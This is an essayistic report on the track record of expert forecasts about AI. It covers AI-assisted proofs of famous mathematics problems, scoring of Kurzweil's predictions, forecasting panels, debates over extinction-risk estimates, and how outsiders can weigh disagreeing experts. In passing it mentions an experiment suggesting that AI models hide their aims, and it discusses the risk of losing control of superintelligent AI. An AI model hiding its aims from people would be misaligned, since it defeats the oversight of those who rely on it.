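The experts' error looks larger in terms of odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The experts expected accuracy to take nearly six years to rise from 19% to 75%, which would multiply the odds by about 13. It actually rose to 94% in 17 months, which multiplied the odds by about 67. If the odds grow by a constant factor each month, progress was more than six times as fast as the median expert had expected.

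### Knowledge of mathematics and knowledge of AI

Predicting when AI would solve a famous problem required knowing both how hard the problem was and how quickly AI was improving. Mathematicians knew more about the problem's difficulty and AI researchers knew more about AI's progress, but neither group forecast well. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Institute said we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the Millennium problems. Not long before the Riemann proof, Tao speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The AI researchers' forecast of 2054 was no better.

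The panel's results also suggest that knowledge of AI gave little advantage in predicting its progress in mathematics, since the panel's computer scientists and economists made similar forecasts. On the Millennium question, the median superforecaster's forecast for 2030 was within 0.1 percentage points of the median expert's, and the public's answers were similar too. Armstrong and Sotala had warned that mathematicians would also be no better than anyone else at predicting AI.

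Mathematicians misjudged AI partly because their picture of it was out of date. Epoch AI quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, for example, who described the abilities of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that did well on Olympiad problems, as "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". A larger problem was that mathematicians had learned to judge difficulty by watching people. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, they had valid cues for how long people would take to solve a problem, but no feedback on whether the same cues worked for machines. Mayland tried to correct for this by reminding himself of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people may be easy for machines, and the reverse.

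Panel members' reasons are more revealing than their job titles. Many who gave low probabilities thought the problems needed deep conceptual breakthroughs or an entirely new kind of AI. One specialist wrote that current AI did not seem able to do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all". Those who gave high probabilities often stressed that computers can verify mathematics. Most of them expected improved language models to be enough when paired with tools such as Lean and with human collaborators, which is much how the Riemann proof came about.

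Many of the forecasters also relied on authority. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier-Stokes. Mayland could not see the work behind this statement, so he had to judge whether Hassabis was "a serious person". He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the median, and said the statement was the biggest influence on his forecast.

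Trusting Hassabis made Mayland's prediction more accurate. A solution to that problem appeared about 20 months after the statement, only slightly late. But OpenAI produced it, so it doesn't confirm that DeepMind's unpublished work was as close to a solution as Hassabis said. The statement may have been useful mainly because it showed outsiders which problem was within reach.

### Known answers and new ideas

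Todd traces the 7% estimate to two mistakes. One was expecting FrontierMath scores to rise more slowly than they did. The other was expecting a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those on FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

Many people shared this expectation. In July 2025, AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. As Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) explains, this did not necessarily mean that AI would make important advances in research, because Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers. A mathematician on the panel pointed out that contestants solve them in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas someone can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without solving it.

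If the gap had been large, AI would have mastered FrontierMath well before it solved famous open problems. But OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, four months before the date Todd gives for the 94% score. This supports Todd's explanation, but the comparison makes AI look better than it was, because a benchmark score includes failures, while companies mostly announce the open problems their models solve. Marcus, a critic of AI companies' claims, later complained that nobody knew how many attempts had failed.

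A model that fails at nearly all open problems can still solve some of them. If it has a 2% chance of solving each of 500 problems, it will solve about ten on average. If it has an independent 5% chance of solving each of the six unsolved Millennium problems, it has a 26% chance of solving at least one. A forecaster who thought about a typical open problem could therefore be right that AI was unlikely to solve it, and still badly underestimate the chance that AI would soon solve a famous one.

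Selection explains less about the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and Sotala had named in advance. Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize the problem partly because a proof should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Perhaps a computer can find such a connection through extensive trial and error. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host compared language models to the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who spent years trying out odd ideas about the planets' orbits. Most failed, but he had accurate observations to test them against. Lean can similarly check a proof, so a model can try many more ideas than a person could.

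The Riemann proof shows signs of both insight and grind. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search, starting with an easier case and moving to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas, and that Claude supplied a vital step near the end. That sounds like insight, but the proof's enormous length suggests grind. According to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians do not yet know how many new ideas the proof contains.

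AI may not have been necessary to prove the hypothesis. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Those mathematicians are still working through it. If the proof is correct, forecasters who expected the problem to stay unsolved for decades were wrong about human mathematics as well as AI.

Armstrong and Sotala's view of insight has held up fairly well. They said that predictions of when an insight will come need a very wide range, not that insight always comes late. Many later forecasters treated the need for insight as a reason to expect a long wait, when it was a reason to be unsure about the timing.

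### Schmidt's forecast and Marcus's reply

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who expected rapid progress. In a July 2025 podcast, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said that AI-based "world class mathematicians" were likely to emerge within a year. He reasoned that mathematics and programming use much smaller languages than ordinary speech and need no data from the outside world, so an AI needs only more electricity to keep practising. He attributed much of this outlook to what he called the "San Francisco consensus", so his forecast partly reflected what people in the AI industry believed.

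Days later, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called the forecast "pure fantasy" in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (Marcus, 2025). They pointed out that an AI system had proved only one theorem of even middling importance by itself, the Robbins conjecture in 1996. They added that olympiad skills were far from the most important ones in research, and that neither OpenAI nor DeepMind had explained how its new system worked, so outsiders had little reason to expect the methods to carry over to other problems.

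These were good reasons to doubt Schmidt, but they didn't justify calling the forecast a fantasy. Davis and Marcus wrote that only time would tell whether the Olympiad result mattered for research. They also reported that the new systems scored 35 points out of 42, while the best of the earlier models they listed had averaged 13 on the same problems. A record going back to 1996 was weak evidence about systems that had improved so much.

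Schmidt was roughly right, though his forecast was too vague to score exactly. OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture ten months after the podcast, and the Jacobian result came two days after the year was up. Whether either result makes an AI a world-class mathematician is a matter of opinion. Schneier still held in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, in August 2026, that AI was "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". The Navier-Stokes solution, which appeared the following month, makes that judgement look too strong, but a model can solve a great problem and still lack other abilities a mathematician needs.

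One correct bold forecast is weak evidence of insight, because people who always predict fast progress would have made it too. Suppose that 10% of commentators understand AI in mathematics, 30% are optimistic about every use of AI, and 60% are neither. Suppose that a year before a success, 60% of those who understand the subject would predict it, along with 90% of the optimists and 5% of the rest. Only about 17% of the people who made the correct forecast would understand the subject, and 75% would be optimists.

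Schmidt's reasons are better evidence than his success. Checkable, self-contained problems turned out to suit AI, and panel members who gave high probabilities had often made a similar argument. Anyone could have examined that argument in 2025 without trusting Schmidt. In the same interview, he said that AI "savants" in every field within five years were "pretty much in the bag". That forecast deserves less credit. His argument about mathematics does not support it, because most fields have nothing like Lean to check an answer and many need data from the outside world.

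People disagree in the same way about what the Riemann proof implies for AI in general. Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Williams thinks the ability to prove it may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. Armstrong and Sotala had noted that everyone knew exactly what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had to establish, whereas nobody could say which insights human-level AI still required. A machine that can search for a proof and check it has no equally clear target when the missing insight is unknown, so even this success does little to help predict when human-level AI will arrive.

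## Why expert forecasts about AI are hard to check

Forecasts about AI can rarely be checked as conclusively as a mathematical proof whose every step a computer can verify. A forecaster and a critic may interpret the same words differently, and so still disagree about whether a prediction came true long after its date has passed.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

In 1999 Ray Kurzweil published The Age of Spiritual Machines, which predicted what life would be like in 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, telling them to be flexible about dates and to accept anything that had come true by 2011. The volunteers took the statements in random order, with one judging all 172 and the others at least ten each. Of their 531 judgements, 42% were "true" (27%) or "weakly true" (15%), 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and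 in 11% of cases the volunteer could not decide.

Kurzweil gave himself much higher scores in his own reviews, with 102 predictions correct out of 108 and 127 out of 147. He discusses all 147 in The Kurzweil Library's *How My Predictions Are Faring*. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, the 102 included 89 predictions he rated "entirely correct" and 13 he rated "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. Leaving out those 13 lowers his score from 94% to 82%, so his leniency about dates explains only a small part of the gap.

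Expert forecasts about AI are hard to check partly because forecasters can interpret their own predictions generously. Kurzweil had predicted that computer displays built into glasses would project images into people's eyes. He counted this as correct because some such displays existed, and pointed out that he had never said they would be common. He had also predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common, and maintained in 2010 that many or even most chips were already three-dimensional. IEEE Spectrum cites a 2008 market study that projected such chips would have only about 25% of the memory market by 2015, and about 6% of the market for other chips.

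The score also depends on how the assessor divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that most local roads would still be conventional. A volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. The passage is wrong if it counts as one prediction and 50% correct if it counts as two, although the correct half required no foresight. Splitting can also lower a score, because one false statement counts as four mistakes if three other statements depend on it.

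Forecasts can be hard to check even with independent judges. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong reports that a second group of volunteers rated only 30% of the statements true or weakly true. That group did not work in random order, so its result deserves less weight, but the difference between the groups shows how open to interpretation the wording was. Some volunteers may also have been unaware of technology that already existed.

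It is also unclear how good 42% is. Armstrong and colleagues found it impressive because many of the statements were specific, such as one about harvesting spare computing power over the internet to create virtual supercomputers. They admit that this view is subjective and that successes look obvious in hindsight. A fair test would compare Kurzweil's statements with what other people expected in 1999, which nobody recorded. One reader suggested making this comparison for future predictions by asking non-experts in advance which ones they agree with.

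Armstrong and colleagues concluded that people should pay more attention to Kurzweil's model, which extends exponential trends in computing, than to his personal judgement, because his scoring of himself suggests he makes poor use of feedback. If he counts most of his misses as hits, he will see little need to change how he forecasts.

### A percentage that was not a probability

Researchers try to prevent such disputes by writing exact questions in advance, but readers may then misunderstand the answers. In 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The panel's organisers first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

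Two readers noticed that the panel had asked for predicted vote shares rather than that probability. The question was what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. A vote share can be very different from a probability. For example, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

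If an expert thinks rapid progress has probability p, the share of votes they should expect it to get is

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

where a is the share of panellists who would choose "rapid" if progress really was rapid, and b is the share who would choose it anyway. One expert might think rapid progress only 10% likely, but expect 95% of the panel to recognise it if it came and 15% to choose it if it didn't. Another might think it 40% likely, but expect only half the panel to call it rapid, and 5% to choose it otherwise. Both should answer 23%.

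Few respondents are likely to have done this calculation, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread the question. The 23% is therefore probably a mix of predicted votes and personal probabilities, in unknown proportions. The Forecasting Research Institute has corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The 28% for slow progress is also a predicted vote share. That scenario's name is misleading too, because the scenario includes a good deal of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. It was still the closest option for someone who expected AI to stall completely.

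The organisers had a good reason for asking about votes. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count votes, so the panel can score the forecasts. One critic suggested asking for both numbers, so readers would learn what the experts believed and researchers would have something to score. The problem affected one of 18 questions and does not undermine the panel's forecasts of benchmark scores or electricity use.

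A question can also have a clear answer that matters less than its title suggests. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) discuss a Metaculus question on which more than 1,300 forecasters put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. The rules defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but they thought that exam results could not even predict whether AI would replace workers. A correct forecast on this question could therefore still be wrong about parity in the ordinary sense.

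### How many forecasts make a track record

Even when questions are clear and measure the right thing, a handful of results can't separate skill from luck. Suppose a forecaster gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right, while someone who flips a coin gets half. A fair test should pass the coin-flipper at most 5% of the time and the forecaster at least 80% of the time. The number of questions it needs is about

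n = ((1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5))² ≈ 37

The square roots measure how much chance affects a single answer, first for the coin-flipper and then for the forecaster. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The bottom of the fraction is the difference between their accuracies. With 37 questions, the pass mark is 24 correct answers, which the coin-flipper reaches about 4.9% of the time.

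Beating a coin flip is a low standard, because simple rules often do better than chance. If predicting that the current trend will continue gives the right answer 60% of the time, it takes about 140 questions to show that a forecaster who is right 70% of the time is better than that rule.

These numbers apply only if the questions are independent, and questions about AI seldom are, because benchmark scores tend to rise together. Many of Kurzweil's predictions were also connected, since faster chips would help predictions about laptops, supercomputers and software all come true. In an extreme case, someone could predict the speed of computers for each of a thousand consecutive minutes and get nearly all the predictions right or nearly all wrong.

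Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't solve this. If questions have an average correlation of ρ, even an unlimited number of them carries no more information than 1/ρ independent questions. To match 37 independent questions, a set must have an average correlation below 1/37, or about 0.027. With an average correlation of 0.3, 100 questions carry about as much information as three independent ones. A forecaster who answered 100 such questions a year would need more than eleven years to match 37 independent questions, even if each year were unrelated to the others.

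Comparing many forecasters doesn't make their forecasts easy to check. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, point out that forecasters and AI labs share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. If ten forecasters expect fast progress because they all accept the same argument, one year of fast progress will improve all ten track records but test only that one argument.

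### Events that are far away or happen only once

Researchers can sometimes check long-range forecasts if they wait long enough. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues checked forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. By 2022 they could see which countries had acquired nuclear weapons and which borders had changed. Specialists had predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists, but were no better at predicting border changes. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think, so this is only modest evidence that expertise can help over 25 years.

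The check was possible because the questions covered many countries, so each forecaster made at least 25 forecasts. Human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should therefore not base policy on estimates of its probability. Their argument has five premises:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify this to reasonable people who disagree.
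2. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only from past cases (induction), from a reliable theory (deduction), or by showing that their personal judgement deserves trust.
3. No past cases are similar enough to extinction by AI.
4. No reliable theory allows anyone to calculate its probability.
5. Nobody can show that their judgement of it deserves trust.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast estimating the risk of extinction from AI with estimating a driver's risk for car insurance. An insurer may group a driver with others in the same city or of the same age, and the estimated risk might change by about 20% depending on the group. Forecasters have compared AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control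 of it.

Defenders of forecasting reply that useful forecasts often concern events with no obvious comparison. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. This shows that forecasters can combine scattered evidence without a neat set of past cases. But it gives much less support to forecasts of extinction, because wars have started many times and the troops on the border were visible.

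Asteroids illustrate premise 4. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer larger ones are, so they can estimate how often a very large one will occur. Physics and data from nuclear tests indicate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI has no comparable theory. Some models estimate how much computing power human-level AI will need from the amount the brain uses, but even a perfect estimate would not show whether people could control the result.

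### Whether judgement can fill the gap

Premise 5 is the most relevant to expert authority, because a forecaster with neither data nor a theory can only ask for trust. Narayanan and Kapoor first point to how widely forecasters disagree. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, which was at least 100 times what the lowest quarter of superforecasters said. In their written reasons, participants speculated about what AI might do but gave no quantitative models.

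People's answers may also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Experts may be less easily influenced, but an estimate that changes this much with the wording doesn't reflect a settled belief.

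Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record would not show whether they exaggerate small risks. They imagine two people who forecast different sets of events. The first always states the true probability. The second does the same, except that they never go below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Under the Brier penalty, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first person is better, because the two differ only on very unlikely events and the effect on their scores is tiny.

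This is a good argument against relying on general track records, but Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call such exaggeration undetectable. If both people forecast the same events, luck affects them equally, and about 80,000 forecasts are enough to detect it. A test that uses only unlikely events can be far shorter. If 300 unrelated events each have a 1% chance of happening, the probability that none of them happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A forecaster who keeps giving 1% to one-in-a-million events would therefore soon look too fearful. But the test would have to use events such as dam failures or bank collapses, and skill at forecasting those might not carry over to AI.

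Critics can also check whether one person's numbers fit together. If an event has a constant chance f each year, the chance that it happens within T years is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade corresponds to at least 1.05% a year. If the yearly risk stayed at 1.05%, the risk over a century would be about 65%. Someone who gave 10% for both periods would have to explain why nearly all the danger falls in the first ten years. They might have a good explanation, such as that people will either solve alignment soon or never get another chance. Comparing forecasts for different periods can reveal a muddled forecast, but consistent forecasts may still be wrong.

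Forecasts are also hard to check because they can change what happens. Sarma and colleagues note that a forecast can help make itself come true, as Moore's law did when chip companies planned around it. A warning can instead help prevent what it predicts. If a government restricts AI because of a predicted disaster and no disaster follows, the restriction may have worked or there may never have been any danger. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay added that it is rarely clear whether estimates of extinction risk already account for efforts to prevent extinction.

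### What follows for policy

Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode, accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, which treats a probability as a degree of belief that changes with evidence. On this view, anyone can assign a probability to a unique event. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this, but they object that a forecaster's belief alone gives nobody else a reason to share it, least of all a government that wants to restrict what people may do.

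A more serious objection concerns premise 1. A government that leaves AI alone also exposes people to a risk they may not accept, and it relies on the belief that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and another reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, so they discuss only why forecasts might be too high. People who think inaction needs just as much justification will reject that starting point, whatever they think of the forecasts.

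Rough probabilities may also be enough for some decisions. Suppose a measure would halve the risk of extinction and cost 0.1% of the loss that extinction would cause. It is worth taking if the risk is above 0.2%, and the median expert and median superforecaster both put the risk above that level. If the measure cost ten times as much, the risk would have to be above 2%, and the two would disagree about whether it is. Unreliable estimates do the most harm in the second case, because the decision depends on whose estimate the government adopts.

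Someone who values every life that might ever exist could set the loss so high that almost any restriction would pass this test. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

### Whether success on other questions earns trust

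Since nobody can have a track record on extinction or human-level AI, listeners may judge a forecaster by their record on other subjects. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this with the example of someone who is very good at predicting elections and predicts that aliens will land within a year. The person's record on elections gives almost no reason to believe the prediction about aliens. Yet they also say that anyone who does use estimates of extinction risk should prefer those of forecasting experts, because on other subjects people trained in forecasting have done better than specialists. This advice assumes that forecasting skill carries over at least partly from other subjects to extinction risk, which is hard to reconcile with their example.

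Skill at forecasting one kind of question can carry over partly to another. If skill at the two kinds has a correlation of r, a forecaster who is two standard deviations better than average at the first should on average be 2r standard deviations better than average at the second, so a correlation of 0.5 would preserve half the advantage. Nobody can measure r between skill at forecasting AI benchmark results and skill at forecasting human extinction. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no relation to their estimates of long-run risk, but this does not measure r, because nobody knows which of those estimates were accurate.

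In 2021, four years before he helped write *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year description of the future called "What 2026 Looks Like". Nardo (2026) checked its claims that December in *Forecasting alpha is running out* and concluded that the technical ones had mostly held up but the political and cultural ones mostly had not.

Kokotajlo predicted that text-predicting programs would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then agents that work in teams. He expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5 × 10²⁵ computing operations, which Nardo counts as correct. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda, AI that would shift people's political views, and an internet divided into separate ideological worlds, such as one for a coalition of Christians. Nardo reports that propaganda grew less than Kokotajlo feared and that the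 internet did not divide this way. Unlike Kurzweil, Kokotajlo readily admitted mistakes, and said he was "probably just wrong" about political persuasion.

The pattern is plausible, but the predictions on the list are less independent than they appear. Most of the failed ones follow from the single assumption that AI would be very good at influencing what people believe, and many of the successful ones follow from the assumption that language models would keep improving as they grew. The evidence may therefore amount to little more than one success and one failure. The two groups are also hard to separate, since Nardo's list of successes includes a forecast about company revenue and another that chatbots would talk about their feelings and companies would control what they said.

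Nardo sees the same pattern in *AI 2027*, which predicted that China would bring its AI companies and computing power under central control by mid-2026. But DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. Nardo describes the scenario's technical forecasts as roughly on track. This is a little generous, since Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that progress in 2025 was noticeably slower than the scenario predicted.

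According to Nardo, forecasters predicted capabilities well because they took steady trends seriously, even when the resulting predictions sounded like science fiction. There is no such trend to show how the public will react to a serious AI accident, or whether the United States and China will negotiate. Nardo thinks questions like these will increasingly decide how AI turns out, so forecasters' track records will become less relevant.

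A forecast of extinction has to predict both what AI will be able to do and how governments will react. Kokotajlo's record is a good reason to listen to his predictions about AI's abilities in the next few years, but a much weaker reason to accept his predictions about governments.

A good record on short-range forecasts is also weaker evidence about long-range ones, even on the same subject. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone with well-calibrated forecasts of next year's benchmark scores may do badly at predicting the date of human-level AI. Tetlock and colleagues' long-range study is somewhat encouraging, because accuracy fell more slowly over time on the topic where specialists had already done better in the short run. If AI is similar, people who have predicted its capabilities well over two years should keep some of their advantage over ten. But the study compared only nuclear weapons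 and borders, which both change far more slowly than AI.

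## How an outsider can choose between experts who disagree

Track records in AI forecasting are short and mostly cover near-term questions, so an outsider who hears two experts contradict each other usually needs other evidence too. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence that could justify a novice in trusting one expert more than another:

1. the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the other's
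2. agreement from additional experts
3. appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including degrees and other credentials
4. each expert's interests and biases
5. each expert's track record

All five are ways to judge the experts rather than the question they disagree about. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains that experts' training gives them such an advantage that a novice has little hope of settling the question directly. But judging experts is hard too. Armstrong and colleagues knew of no evidence that people are skilled at choosing between competing experts, so they recommended objective criteria over personal impressions.

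### Judging an argument without being able to check it

Goldman calls a statement esoteric for a listener who can't tell whether it is true, and exoteric for one who can. Most of the important statements in a technical dispute are esoteric for a novice. If a researcher says an experiment shows that AI models hide their aims, a novice usually can't check the experiment or tell how far the result applies to later models.

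A novice who can't tell whether the experts' answers are correct can still watch how they argue. If one expert answers every piece of evidence the other offers, and the other never manages a reply, Goldman thinks this is some sign that the first has greater expertise. He considers speed and fluency much weaker signs, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too.

An outsider listening to two experts argue has to infer who knows more, and from that who is right. Both inferences are uncertain. Suppose the better-informed expert wins 70% of their arguments and is right in 65% of their disagreements. If winning is otherwise unrelated to the truth, the winner is right with probability 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35, or 56%, which is only slightly better than a coin flip.

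In AI, a company researcher may also leave an objection unanswered because the answer is confidential. And critics can raise several good objections to a forecast that turns out to be roughly right, as Marcus and Davis did with Schmidt's 2025 prediction about AI mathematicians.

### Counting experts

A novice might instead ask how many other experts support each side. Goldman warns that extra supporters sometimes add no evidence. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever the guru believes, a listener who knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from theirs. Similarly, a rumour becomes no more credible when a fourth person repeats it without checking it.

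Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show this. If experts X and Y both believe a claim, a listener should multiply the odds that it is true by

[P(X believes it | true) / P(X believes it | false)] × [P(Y believes it | X does, true) / P(Y believes it | X does, false)]

If Y always follows X, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so Y's agreement adds nothing. Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y follows X only 40% of the time, provided that Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right.

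Suppose three experts each believe 60% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so one expert's belief doubles the odds that a claim is true. If all three believe a claim and judged it independently, the odds multiply by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which takes a listener from 50% to 89%. If two of them copied the third, the odds only double, and the listener should stop at 67%. A minority of three independent experts can therefore outweigh ten opponents who all copy one colleague, because the three multiply the odds of their view by 8 and the ten multiply the odds of theirs by only 2.

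Most experts are only partly independent of each other. Suppose the second and third experts copy a colleague half the time and judge for themselves the other half. Each will then share a colleague's belief 80% of the time when it is true and 65% of the time when it is false, so each multiplies the odds by about 1.23. All three experts together multiply the odds by about 3, which brings the listener to 75%. The second and third experts therefore still add evidence, but the three together provide less than two independent experts would.

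In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that dependent opinions are always worthless. They might have value, for instance, because followers choose whom to follow. If a hundred capable researchers could have adopted any of ten leaders' views and most chose the same leader, their choice is some evidence that this leader is reliable. Goldman's formula allows for this, because such followers would be less likely to share the leader's belief if it were false than if it were true. The evidence is weak if they chose the leader because the leader was famous or worked in the same lab.

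The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that listeners should assume experts formed their beliefs independently unless they have a reason not to. Goldman replied that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person. He thinks a supporter adds weight if they reached the belief by a separate route, such as their own experiment, or if they examined a colleague's reasons critically and could have rejected them. A novice can sometimes find out whether an expert did either.

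### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, for their work on deep learning, but they disagree about whether AI could destroy humanity. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun did not sign. Hinton told the BBC in December 2024 that he saw a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years, and Bengio was still warning of the dangers in October 2026. LeCun has dismissed such fears as nonsense. He argues that language models will not lead to what he calls human-level AI, machines that understand and plan in the physical world as people do. He also argues that engineers can build later systems to stay within limits people set.

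The two-to-one majority is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a listener starts with a 10% chance that the danger is serious, then doubles the odds for each expert who says it is and halves them for each who says it isn't. If all three opinions are independent, LeCun's cancels one of the others, and the listener's estimate rises to 18%. If Bengio's view depends on Hinton's as much as in the half-copying example, the estimate rises only to 12%.

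Hinton's and Bengio's judgments are probably only partly independent of each other. They have known each other for decades, and both began to warn the public in the spring of 2023, after seeing the same new language models. But both had spent their careers building such systems, which gave them the knowledge to check the case for danger and a reason to resist it. LeCun can't have copied his dissent from them, though it may reflect the views of colleagues at Meta, where he worked for many years.

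Three famous people are a poor sample of a field. Many more AI experts gave estimates in the 2022 tournament, and their median estimate of the risk was well below Hinton's. Those experts influence each other too, but a listener who knows their estimates has little reason to give much extra weight to the disagreement among the three prize-winners.

### Credentials: the Dartmouth proposal

Goldman regards credentials as another form of agreement. Established experts certify newcomers who have mastered the methods and accept the propositions that the established experts consider fundamental. If a whole field is mistaken about something, it may grant credentials partly for accepting the mistake.

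The early history of AI is a good test because one side, the four organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, had much better credentials than the other. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely "that a machine can be made to simulate it". They planned to spend the summer working on language and on getting machines to form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves.

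They were highly qualified. Claude Shannon had created information theory. Marvin Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning by nerve cells and had written a doctoral thesis on the subject. Nathaniel Rochester had co-designed the IBM 701, a large computer in wide use. John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth, had worked on the theory of computing machines and on how a brain might represent its surroundings.

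The proposal was fairly careful. McCarthy and colleagues divided the problem into seven topics, including networks of artificial neurons and the role of randomness in creativity, and knew that trying every possible answer was inefficient. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that McCarthy's group was confident because its members had often solved complicated problems by starting with a simple model and improving it, and intelligence looked like another such problem. Computers were already doing calculations that had previously required highly skilled people, and nobody had yet realised that understanding an ordinary English sentence would be much harder for a machine.

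"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" conceded in 1955 that the computers of the time might be too small and slow to imitate many of the brain's higher functions, but said the major obstacle was people's inability to write programs that took full advantage of the machines they had. This was a misjudgment, since computers did not use language fluently until more than sixty years later, with vastly more computing power.

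### Credentials: Dreyfus's attack

According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus as a consultant to evaluate work led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Brey adds that Dreyfus had no training in computing and got the job through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) concluded that the field kept repeating a pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulties.

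Dreyfus found early success followed by stalled progress in game playing, problem solving and machine translation. Pattern recognition, the fourth area he reviewed, had no easy early success. Newell and Simon's chess program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in 1960, and Dreyfus saw no real improvement after that. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, yet programs still could not use context to choose the right meaning of a word. One researcher praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had supposedly missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus pointed out that Pappus had published it around the year 300.

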